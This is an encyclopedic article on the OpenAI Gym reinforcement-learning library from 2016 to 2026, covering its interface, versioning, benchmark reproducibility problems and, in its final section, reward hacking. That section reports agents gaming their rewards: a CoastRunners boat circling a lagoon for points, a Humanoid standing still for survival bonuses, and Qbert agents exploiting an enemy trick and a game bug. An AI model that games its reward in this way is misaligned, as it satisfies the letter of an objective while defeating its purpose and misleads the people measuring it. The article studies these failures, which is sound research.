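# OpenAI Gym: the standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, 2016 to 2026

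## The 2016 release and how the interface works

OpenAI Gym is an open-source Python library for reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The library contains tasks, called environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart, playing Atari games and making a simulated robot hop. All of them respond to the same few commands, so a researcher can write a learning program once and try it on many tasks. Silicon Republic's *New ‘gym’ for AI developers packed with Asteroids, Pong and Space Invaders* (2016) dates the public release to 27 April 2016. OpenAI was then a non-profit research company less than five months old, and it had first built Gym for its own researchers. The last version of Gym dates from 2022, and the nonprofit Farama Foundation continues development in a successor, Gymnasium.

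### The loop of observation, action and reward

RL separates the program that learns, the agent, from the environment it acts in. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation (such as a screen image or a set of joint angles) and a reward, which is a single number. Over many steps, an RL algorithm adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct actions. In a launch-day interview, NVIDIA's *Train Your Reinforcement Learning Agents at the OpenAI Gym*, Gym developer John Schulman said that RL also differs from ordinary machine learning because the agent's decisions affect which data it learns from, so it has to explore unknown situations in case they hold large rewards.

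The formal name for such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The task has a state, and fixed rules or probabilities determine the next state and the reward from only the current state and the agent's action. The agent doesn't see the state directly, so it chooses actions based on observations that may show only part of it. For instance, a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction.

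Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, write the fully observable case as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \rho_0, \gamma, T)$. The first two entries are the sets of states and actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, $r$ the reward, and $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks rewards that come later, and $T$ is the number of steps allowed. Partial observability adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. The agent's policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, should make the expected discounted reward large:

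$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Gym includes only tasks divided into episodes, each a single run from a randomly drawn starting state to an end. In *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the whitepaper that followed the release, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues state that the agent's goal is to reach a high expected total reward per episode in as few episodes as possible.

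### What OpenAI wanted to fix

In its announcement, OpenAI named two things slowing RL research. One was a shortage of good benchmarks. Large labelled datasets such as ImageNet had driven progress in image recognition, and the nearest equivalent in RL would be a large and varied collection of environments. The existing open-source collections had too little variety and were often hard to install.

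The other obstacle was that published papers did not use exactly the same task definitions. A small change to the reward or the set of allowed actions can make a task far easier or harder, and then two papers' scores mean different things. In the pole-balancing task "cart-pole", for example, Gym gives the agent +1 for every step. An older convention, which the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page still documents as an option, gives 0 for every step and −1 when the pole falls. Under the older rule, the undiscounted total is −1 whether the pole falls at step 10 or step 190, so it can't be compared with a Gym score even though both tasks have the same name.

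Earlier projects had also tried to standardise RL experiments. *RL-Glue* (Tanner and White, 2009) split an experiment into four programs: the agent, the environment, one that ran the experiment, and one that passed messages among the other three. The messages could travel over network sockets, so a researcher could write the agent in Java and the environment in C++. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (ALE; Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) was narrower but very influential. It used an emulator of the Atari 2600 console to turn each game into an RL task. By default, the observation is one frame of 160 by 210 pixels. The actions are the 18 combinations of joystick position and button, and the reward is usually the change in score between frames.

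The third predecessor, RLLab, appeared in the same month as Gym. It is the benchmark of Duan and colleagues, and Schulman helped develop it. It has 31 tasks in continuous control, where an action is a set of quantities, such as motor torques, rather than a choice from a short list. Fifteen are deliberately harder versions of five basic tasks. In some of these, the agent sees positions but has to infer velocities. In the NVIDIA interview, Schulman acknowledged taking inspiration and code from RL-Glue and the ALE, and said that Gym also incorporated the Berkeley work on RLLab.

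### The commands

A complete episode in the original Gym takes a few lines of Python. In this one the agent acts at random:

```python
env = gym.make("CartPole-v0")
obs = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = env.action_space.sample()   # a learning agent would choose here
    obs, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

The first command, `make`, looks up a name in a registry, which pairs each name with a task's code and settings. Anyone can add an entry. Schwab's slides for a university course on deep RL, *OpenAI Gym Recitation* (2017), register a variant of FrozenLake, a small puzzle about crossing a grid of ice, under the name `Deterministic-4x4-FrozenLake-v0`. The variant uses the same code as the standard puzzle, with a setting that stops the ice from being slippery. Because the variant has its own name, a paper that gives the name also specifies the setting.

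`reset` begins an episode: it draws a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` does most of the work. It takes the agent's action, advances the simulation by one step and returns four values:

- `observation`, in whatever form the environment uses
- `reward`, a number
- `done`, which is true once the episode is over, so that the user must call `reset` before going on
- `info`, a dictionary of debugging details

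The single `done` value is true whether the pole has fallen or time has run out. Later maintainers split it into two values, so `step` in Gymnasium returns five values. An optional `render` command draws the scene for a human viewer.

Every environment also declares an action space and an observation space, which specify the legal actions and the form of the observations. `Discrete(n)` means a whole number from 0 to n − 1, `Box` means an array of real numbers, each within bounds, and `MultiDiscrete` and `Tuple` cover combinations. In the toy task Taxi, the observation is one integer, while in the Atari game Breakout it is an array of pixel values. A general-purpose agent's code can read the declared spaces and adapt. For example, if the action space is `Discrete(4)`, the code builds a neural network with four outputs, one for each action. The `sample` call in the example above draws a random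 legal action from the action space, whatever the task.

Wrappers let researchers change a task slightly without touching its code. A wrapper is a layer of code around an environment that accepts the same commands and changes what passes through it. Gym's documentation gives the example of a navigation task whose observations contain the positions of the agent and the target. A wrapper can subtract one position from the other and pass on only the difference, provided that it also declares the new observation space. OpenAI's change log lists FrameStack among the wrappers added in August 2019. It joins several recent frames into one observation, which largely solves the Pong problem because two frames are enough to show which way the ball is moving.

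The number at the end of an environment's name is its version. Brockman and colleagues guaranteed that any change to an environment would raise this number, since scores from before and after a change are not comparable. The change log has many examples. Taxi went from v2 to v3 when a contributor noticed that the map lacked a wall described in the original paper. The Atari games moved to v4 in May 2017 with a new release of the ALE, although the differences in results were minor. The guarantee may not have been absolute, since OpenAI repaired the robot task Fetch-slide in May 2019 to make it solvable, and the log entry mentions no new version number.

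Versions fix the task, but the results of a run also depend on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Gym had no proper support for seeds at its release, and OpenAI added it a month later, on 28 May 2016.

### One episode of CartPole

In CartPole, a pole is attached to a cart by an unmotorized hinge, and the agent has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart. An observation consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle (in radians) and angular velocity. Each number starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. At every step the agent must choose one of two actions, 0 to push left or 1 to push right, and the force is always the same size. Each step, including the last, covers 0.02 seconds of simulated time and earns a reward of +1.

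A printout that a user named ryo posted on a programmers' forum shows how this works in an episode of CartPole-v0. At the start, the cart is almost still (velocity 0.004) and the pole leans about 2° to the left (angle −0.039). The agent pushes left, which changes the cart's velocity to −0.191 and starts the pole swinging to the right at 0.264 radians per second. The agent then pushes right, which nearly cancels both effects, bringing the cart's velocity back to 0.005 and the pole's rate of turn to −0.041. The agent earns one point for each of these two steps.

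The episode before it in the same printout did worse, ending on its 14th step with a total reward of 14. In its last printed observation, the pole's angle is 0.202 radians (11.6°) and the pole is falling at 1.05 radians per second. Another 0.02 seconds at that speed adds 0.021 radians, which brings the pole to 12.8°, where the episode ended.

The episode ended because the pole tilted past the limit, which is 12° in either direction. An episode also ends if the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track or, in v0, after 200 steps, which is four seconds of balancing. Some older accounts give the wrong angle, including OpenAI's *CartPole v0*, a page of the project's old wiki, which puts the limit at 20.9°. The source code sets it at 12°, which is about 0.209 radians, so someone probably read radians as degrees and moved the decimal point. The same page gives the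 observable range as 41.8°, when the correct figure is 0.418 radians, or 24°. Ryo's printout confirms the 12° limit, since the episode would have continued if the limit were 20.9°.

According to the wiki page, CartPole-v0 is solved when the agent averages at least 195 points over 100 consecutive episodes. The maximum score per episode is 200, which leaves little room for failure. An agent that drops the pole at step 75 in four episodes and lasts the full 200 steps in the other 96 averages exactly 195. Version 1 raised the time limit to 500 steps and the threshold to 475.

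### The launch collection

Gym came with these groups of environments:

| Group | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | Solves small physics problems from the RL literature | `CartPole-v0` |
| Toy text | Solves very small tasks with text displays | `FrozenLake-v0` |
| Algorithmic | Learns to copy or reverse sequences, or to add long numbers | `Copy-v0` |
| Atari | Plays Atari 2600 games through the ALE, from the screen or the console's memory | `SpaceInvaders-v0` |
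| Board games | Plays Go, on a 9×9 or 19×19 board, against the program Pachi | `Go9x9-v0` |
| 2D and 3D robots | Moves simulated bodies, some of them adapted from RLLab | `Hopper-v0` |

The tasks were deliberately varied in difficulty. CartPole is a beginner's exercise, while Schulman told NVIDIA that some of the robot tasks had become plausibly solvable only in the previous year or so. In the algorithmic tasks, the agent has to discover for itself a procedure that seems trivial for a computer, and most of these tasks need memory. Experimenters can make them harder by lengthening the sequence.

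The robot tasks ran on MuJoCo, a then-proprietary physics engine designed to simulate bodies in contact quickly and accurately. Its makers offered free trial licences, but OpenAI warned in its first README that Gym could not set up the engine for users. This dependency was awkward because OpenAI had complained about environment collections that were hard to install, and it affected the tasks that were newest to RL. By mid-2016 OpenAI had also added environments based on Box2D, an open-source engine for two-dimensional physics, and on the video game Doom.

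### The design choices and the reasons for them

Gym specifies the environment's interface and leaves the agent's design to the user. This is the clearest break with RL-Glue, which also prescribed the form of the agent program. Brockman and colleagues defend the choice by describing two ways to write an agent. An "online" agent receives the observation, reward and `done` value at every step and learns a little each time. In the "batch" style, the agent only maps observations to actions, and separate code collects the rewards and computes an update later. A standard agent interface would have suited one style and hindered the other. The drawback is that Gym's users could swap environments freely but not agents, because each research group structured its learning code differently.

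A second choice was to measure both an algorithm's final performance, meaning the average reward per episode once learning is over, and its sample complexity, meaning how much experience it needs to get there. Brockman and colleagues wanted both because a team with enough computers can raise the final score of a mediocre method, so final scores alone may reflect computing budgets. To measure sample complexity, they suggested counting the episodes before the average reward passes a threshold, such as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves, though they admitted that such thresholds are ad hoc. Episodes also vary in length. In CartPole, a bad agent's episode may last 14 steps and a good agent's 200, so the same number of episodes can represent very different amounts of experience.

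Measuring learning requires a record of the whole run. Gym therefore came with a Monitor, which logged every step and reset, could save occasional videos, and produced the data for a learning curve. The whitepaper lists this as "monitoring by default", although in the launch examples the user had to switch the logging on and name a folder for it. In November 2016 OpenAI stopped the Monitor from recording seeds, which made a logged run harder to repeat. In December the Monitor became a wrapper that users added themselves.

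Users could upload their results to a website with a scoreboard for each environment, but OpenAI did not want a contest. "What matters for research isn't your score", the announcement said, since people can tune a method to one task or even write the solution by hand. In supervised learning, organisers guard against this by hiding the test answers, but RL has no such answers to hide, and Brockman and colleagues thought that running everyone's code on unseen environments would require too much computing. Instead, they asked users for a written description, with parameters and a link to the code, so that others could reproduce the result and judge whether the method was overfitted.

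Bellemare and colleagues had already followed a stricter rule, tuning their Atari agents on five games and then testing them on 50 others. One of their methods did reasonably well on the five but much worse on the rest, a failure that a scoreboard for a single game cannot reveal. Gym included dozens of Atari games, so researchers could still follow that procedure, but neither the software nor the website required it.

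Peer review also depends on people wanting to review, and a ranked list encourages them to compete instead. In slides from spring 2017, Schwab told students they could look at other people's solutions on the site and "compete for the best scoreboard". The website was gone by January 2018.

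## Gym as a shared benchmark: what became comparable and what did not

Gym's Atari games and MuJoCo robots soon became the usual tests for new RL algorithms. The Atari games were already famous because DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) had reached human-level scores on many of them in 2015. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reported that hundreds of papers had used that environment. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) called the MuJoCo locomotion tasks the most popular benchmarks for continuous control. In these tasks, a simulated body, such as the one-legged Hopper, earns reward mainly for moving forward.

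Shared tasks let a research group compare its scores with other groups' published scores without rerunning their experiments. Mania and colleagues did this with nine other algorithms, using numbers from four earlier papers. They left out one paper's scores on Humanoid and Swimmer because those scores came from RLLab's versions of the tasks, which differ from Gym's in their observations or rewards.

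Gym partly succeeded as a shared benchmark. If two papers reported results on Hopper-v1, readers could be fairly sure that both had used the same task, but much less sure that the algorithm with the higher score was better.

### Seeds, codebases and network sizes

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran four popular algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on Gym's MuJoCo tasks. All four train a neural network to choose actions, and all have hyperparameters, settings such as network size that the researcher picks before training. Most of the experiments used Hopper-v1 and HalfCheetah-v1, with five runs per setting, each from a different random seed.

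Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were far apart, and a t-test, which estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap, gave p = 0.0016 (t = −9.09). Researchers would normally read that as strong evidence that one algorithm beats another, but both groups used the same algorithm with the same settings, so the result was a false positive. One split can't show how often this happens, but Henderson and colleagues cite papers of the time that relied on even weaker evidence, either averaging fewer than five runs or reporting only the best few of a larger number.

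Scores also depended on who had written the code. The table gives the average final score (± standard error) of three implementations of TRPO after two million steps, with the same hyperparameters:

| TRPO code | Hopper-v1 | HalfCheetah-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2015) | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| RLLab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

Of the three TRPO implementations, the one in Baselines, OpenAI's own collection of algorithms, did best on Hopper and worst by far on HalfCheetah. A new algorithm that scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah would look much better or much worse than TRPO, depending on which implementation it was compared with.

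Network size mattered just as much. PPO averaged 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units, although both sizes were common in the literature. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network requires retuning other settings. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the task. DDPG had the highest average of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah (5,037) and the lowest on Hopper (1,632), so a paper that reported only HalfCheetah results would make DDPG look better than it should.

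They advised running many seeds, testing differences for significance, publishing every setting along with the code, and checking that a rewritten baseline matches the original's scores. They did not name a sufficient number of runs because it varies with the algorithm and the task.

### A linear policy and a hundred seeds

Mania and colleagues wanted to find the simplest algorithm that could do well on these tasks. Their policy has no neural network. It multiplies the observation by a matrix $M$, and the result is the action. To train it, they add a small random matrix $\delta_k$ to $M$ and run an episode, subtract the same matrix and run another, and then move $M$ towards whichever version earned more. With $N$ random directions per update, the basic rule is

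$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[r(M+\nu\delta_k)-r(M-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

where $r$ is the total reward of an episode, $\nu$ sets the size of the perturbation and $\alpha$ the size of the step. Their full method, augmented random search (ARS), also divides each step by the standard deviation of the rewards and rescales the observations. One variant ignores the least promising directions.

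Tested on three random seeds, as was customary at the time, augmented random search (ARS) learned roughly as efficiently as the best published methods. It scored 11,600 on Humanoid, the highest result its developers had found in the literature. Success on these tasks was therefore weak evidence that an algorithm needed its complexity or its neural network.

ARS also needed little compute. On a single machine with 48 processors, the median Humanoid run reached a score of 6,000 in 21 minutes. Mania and colleagues could therefore repeat the test with 100 seeds, which few groups had the compute to do with other methods. ARS succeeded on about 70% of seeds for every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded on only 20%. These failures were hard to see in the three-seed results, partly because Mania and colleagues had chosen the hyperparameters that worked best on those same three seeds.

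This kind of tuning undermines the measure Brockman and colleagues wanted Gym to promote, which was how much experience an algorithm needs. On Walker2d, dropping the least promising directions cut the reported figure from 89,600 episodes to 24,000, but neither number includes the episodes used to try out settings. Mania and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simple minimisation exercise. If you try many step sizes on one function, you will eventually find one that reaches the minimum in a single step. Reporting that the method needs one step would be absurd, because that step size would fail on the next function. They recommended tuning on some problems and evaluating on others, much as the ALE's creators had done with their five training games.

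Some of the trouble came from the tasks. Humanoid-v1 gives a survival bonus of 5 points for every step until the body falls, so a Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. Earlier papers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success, but Mania and colleagues considered neither a meaningful test of walking and used 6,000 instead. The bonus also caused ARS to get stuck on policies that just stood still, so they subtracted it during training and restored it for evaluation. Their final scores were therefore on the same scale as those in other papers, although ARS had learned from a different reward.

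### Atari games that an agent could memorise

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In almost every game, the same joystick movements from the same start lead to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions without responding to the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the action sequences it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points on Asterix and 1,432 on Space Invaders, about twice DQN's 3,501 and 673. It scored lower than DQN on the other three games tested, but under an earlier protocol it had beaten the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

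Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each frame, the emulator ignores the agent's new choice $a$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it last executed:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

With sticky actions at $\varsigma = 0.25$, the Brute's score fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN scored 3,123 and 687, close to its earlier results. A third algorithm, which used hand-designed features and did not rely on memorising, lost almost a fifth of its score on both games. Scores varied enough between runs that this drop may be noise, but sticky actions could make some games slightly harder for all algorithms.

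Gym already countered determinism by making each action last for a random number of frames. Machado and colleagues considered this the closest alternative to their own method, but the agent could not react to anything during those frames, and every new action took effect at once. DeepMind had begun each episode with a random number of idle steps. The rest of the game stays deterministic under that scheme, and methods like the Brute still do well.

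Atari papers differed in other ways besides randomness. Some researchers ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, and others only when the game was over. Some tuned their hyperparameters separately for each game. Some reported the best policy found during training, which hides the collapse of an unstable algorithm. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only at game over and reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at several fixed points, up to 200 million frames. Playing 200 million frames continuously would take about 38 days, which helps explain why researchers preferred copying old scores to rerunning old algorithms.

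### Settings behind the version names

Gym's versioned names recorded some of these choices, but in a code that readers had to look up. Gym's documentation lists these defaults:

| Version | Frames per action | Chance of a sticky action | Actions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Random, set by the pair (2, 5) | 25% | Only those the game uses |
| v4 | Random, set by the pair (2, 5) | 0% | Only those the game uses |
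| v5 | Fixed at 5 | 25% | All 18 |

The move from v0 to v4 removed sticky actions, and v5 brought them back. In the older versions, the suffix "Deterministic" fixed the number of frames per action, and "NoFrameskip" turned off frame skipping so that users could add their own with a wrapper. `Breakout-v0`, `Breakout-v4`, `BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4` and `ALE/Breakout-v5` are four different tasks, so the name "Breakout" alone does not identify which one a paper used.

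In version 0.11 of the ALE, the Farama Foundation cut the number of registered Atari names from 960 to 210. It kept v5, which follows the advice of Machado and colleagues, and NoFrameskip-v4, which it describes as the most popular. NoFrameskip-v4 has neither sticky actions nor random frame skips, so unless users add randomness, they get the deterministic games that the Brute algorithm exploited.

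Towers, Terry and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *Gymnasium v1.0*, also describe a problem with the software: Gym's Atari support relied on "a fork of a fork" of the ALE, a fork being a separately developed copy of a project's code. A few years after the ALE's release as a C++ library, Ben Goodrich of the University of Tennessee added a Python interface to a public version of it. OpenAI forked his version, renamed it Atari-Py and made Gym depend on it, so Gym's users did not get the ALE developers' bug fixes or new games. Meanwhile, DeepMind had made major modifications of its own and published only some of them.

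The ALE's developers objected that this made results hard to reproduce, since different groups could be running different software under the same benchmark name. Towers and colleagues call the concern well founded. The ALE's developers agreed with OpenAI and DeepMind to merge the Python connection into the ALE itself, have Gym depend on the ALE directly, and add DeepMind's changes to the public version. The last step came in October 2024, when Gymnasium's maintainers released version 1.0 and moved the Atari environments from Gymnasium into the ALE project.

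### The wiki that replaced the scoreboards

After OpenAI dropped its results website, users recorded their scores on *Leaderboard*, a page of the OpenAI Gym wiki that anyone could edit. For many tasks, it lists the number of episodes an agent needed before it "solved" the task. One user entered zero for both MountainCarContinuous and BipedalWalker, with the note "use close-form preset policy". The user had written down a formula for the actions, so there was nothing to learn. The user was open about this, and it is useful to know that a formula is enough. But the column was meant to measure learning speed, and a zero can't be compared with the 47,956 episodes of another BipedalWalker entry.

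Other entries changed the task. One user reports a score of 12,600 on Humanoid with a limit of 2,000 steps per episode. The usual limit is 1,000, and an agent that stays upright for twice as long has twice as long to collect reward, so this score is not directly comparable with the 11,600 reported by Mania and colleagues.

A CarRacing entry had a more serious fault. Solving the task requires an average score of 900 over 100 episodes, and the entry's claimed score is 901. According to a note on the page, the entry's creators had given back some of the points that the agent lost when it "died", to make training easier. Altering the reward in training is legitimate, and Mania and colleagues did it too, but the entry's creators mistakenly kept the altered reward for the evaluation. Other users tested the published agent without it and got a score of 820. They reported the error to the creators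 and found a similar one in another project.

This was the peer review Brockman and colleagues had hoped for. It worked because the creators had published their code and someone ran it. The entry of 901 still stayed in the table, with an asterisk.

### Are results interchangeable now?

Recent studies suggest that the problems of 2017 have outlasted Gym. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues trained agents with five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, using the same hyperparameters and five runs per game. Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example.

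The three better implementations still differed significantly from one another on nine of the 56 games. At a 5% significance level, about three such differences should appear by chance, so some of the weaker ones may not be real. The gap on Atlantis was certainly real, and the environment library caused it. Baselines averaged 2.09 million points there, against 0.88 million for Stable Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL. Baselines ran on Gym, which by default allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while the other two ran on Gymnasium, which stops at 108,000 (half an hour of play). When Hundal and colleagues imposed the same limit on Baselines, its Atlantis score fell to 0.85 million, and the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis also disappeared. The implementations still differed on the other six games. On Chopper Command, for example, Baselines scored less than a fifth as much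 as the others.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of a 2017 study that had recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah, using a different implementation of DDPG. Two of the three recommendations no longer held. In both cases, the recommended setting tied with at least one alternative, so the old advice had become unnecessary rather than harmful. They also found 23 papers that had treated different implementations as equivalent.

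Libraries still differ on when an episode ends. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports that CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end an episode by default when the agent loses a life, whereas Gymnasium and Google's Dopamine do not. Machado and colleagues had recommended a single rule for ending episodes eight years earlier. Castro also shows that the choice of games can change the ranking of DQN and its successor Rainbow.

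Results still vary between random seeds. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and a newer algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, including 11 of Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of each task's range of scores. On 21 tasks from a separate collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, the gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, which varied least of the algorithms they tested. In their comparison experiments on image classification, the gap never exceeded 5%.

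The usual error bars hide much of the variation between runs. A standard error measures uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the runs still vary just as much. On one pendulum task, 30% of PPO runs failed completely, and even the wider band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them.

Differences between algorithms can still be large enough to exceed the variation between runs. On five Atari games, Tanaka and Mahmood found that Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones. But as of 2026, a small lead over a number copied from another paper means little unless both results come from the same implementation and environment settings, with enough seeds to show how much the results vary.

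### The interface and the people using it

Gym's basic commands caused few of these problems, though the single `done` value did lead to errors. The environments and their upkeep caused more. OpenAI built its Atari tasks on a copy of the ALE that diverged from the original, removed sticky actions in v4, and set survival bonuses that rewarded standing still. Gym and Gymnasium also have different frame limits, which is the kind of change that version numbers were supposed to make visible.

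The remaining faults come from how researchers run experiments. No environment library can make them run 100 seeds, count the episodes spent on tuning or restore the original reward before an evaluation. However, one problem is partly due to Gym's design. Gym standardised the environment but not the agent, so the developers of each algorithm library wrote their own wrappers to handle events such as lost lives, and those wrappers change the task.

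The best defence of Gym is that its shared tasks let people find these faults. Henderson and colleagues could attribute TRPO's different scores to the code because each codebase ran the same task. If each had come with its own HalfCheetah, the task could have explained the differences equally well. Hundal and colleagues could trace the Atlantis gap to a single default for much the same reason. Castro makes a related case for keeping the Atari games even though agents now score highly on them. Reviewers know the games well enough to criticise a result, and professional designers made them for human players, so RL researchers could not shape them to suit their own methods.

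Finding a fault did not always lead to a fix. Merging the ALE fork required an agreement with two companies, and no one has had the authority to impose a common rule on the algorithm libraries for when an Atari episode ends.

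## Reward hacking and specification gaming in Gym environments

A reproducible score may still not measure what the researcher wanted. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as stated but not its purpose. A mild example is the simulated Humanoid that collects its survival bonus by standing still. Researchers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking" when the objective is the reward the agent trains on.

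Gym is convenient for studying the problem because the reward is a single number, separate from the observation. In most of Gym's own tasks, a few lines of Python compute that number, and OpenAI encouraged users in an early README to browse the code. The Atari games are a partial exception, since their rewards come from the original game's scoring. In either case a researcher can replace the reward, hide it from the agent or compare it with another measure. This short wrapper does all three:

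```python
class ProxyReward(gym.Wrapper):
    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, done, info = self.env.step(action)
        info["true_reward"] = reward      # recorded, but not used in training
        return obs, proxy(obs, action), done, info
```

The agent trains on the value `proxy` returns, while the original reward goes into the `info` dictionary for the researcher to read later. The reward used in training is called the proxy reward, and the measure of what the researcher wants is called the true reward.

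### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game ran in Universe, not in Gym's own collection. Universe was an OpenAI library that used Gym's interface to train agents on ordinary software such as browser games.

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

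The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI did not report how many training runs ended in the lagoon.

DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards on the way to a goal to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is optimal unless the extra reward is "potential-based", meaning that it has the form

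$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns a value to each state, such as the boat's distance along the course. With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 1, a boat that returns to its starting point loses what it gained on the way out, so circling adds no reward. The targets in CoastRunners gave points on every lap. But they were part of the game's own scoring, and OpenAI's mistake was to adopt that scoring without checking what it rewarded.

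OpenAI suggested three remedies: imitating human players, asking people to judge the agent's behaviour, and inferring a sensible goal from many similar games. It also warned that an inferred goal could be wrong. An agent that learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes were much higher.

### A backflip without a reward function

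Six months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the second remedy on MuJoCo robots and Atari games in Gym (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). They hid the reward from the agent and trained a neural network to predict it from human judgments.

A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or skip the pair. The predictor $\hat{r}$ assigns a reward to every step, and the model assumes that the chance of someone preferring clip 1 depends on the total predicted reward of each clip:

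$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, an ordinary RL algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and the agent's new behaviour supplies new clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, to allow for human error.

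The researchers used the method to teach the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. With 800 comparisons, they taught the HalfCheetah robot to run on one leg. They gave the feedback for these tricks themselves and had no reward function to score the results, so the evidence consists of videos.

The tests on standard tasks were more rigorous because Gym's hidden reward could be used to measure success. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as ordinary RL with the real reward. Contractors who did not know the algorithm gave the feedback on six of the eight. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert, for instance, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short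 clips of the game are hard to judge.

An environment can reveal the goal even when its reward is hidden. In Gym's version of Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, which gives a learning algorithm information about which states to avoid. Even a constant positive reward would teach the agent to stay upright, as Humanoid's survival bonus does. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed all episode endings that depended on the agent's behaviour. In the robot tasks, they replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, like the rest of the reward. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They dropped Gym's penalty for large motor torques because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

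Agents can also hack a learned reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped because people could judge the odd behaviour as it emerged.

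### Two exploits in Qbert

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on Qbert and seven other Atari games in Gym, using a simple evolution strategy. The strategy makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, plays one episode with each, and combines the best 50 into the next network. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours.

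One agent learned to earn points by luring an enemy off the pyramid. It waited until the enemy was next to it and then jumped, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep doing this instead of finishing the level.

Another agent found a bug in the game. It completed the first level and then hopped around in what looked like a random pattern. The blocks began to blink, the game did not advance to the second level, and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happened.

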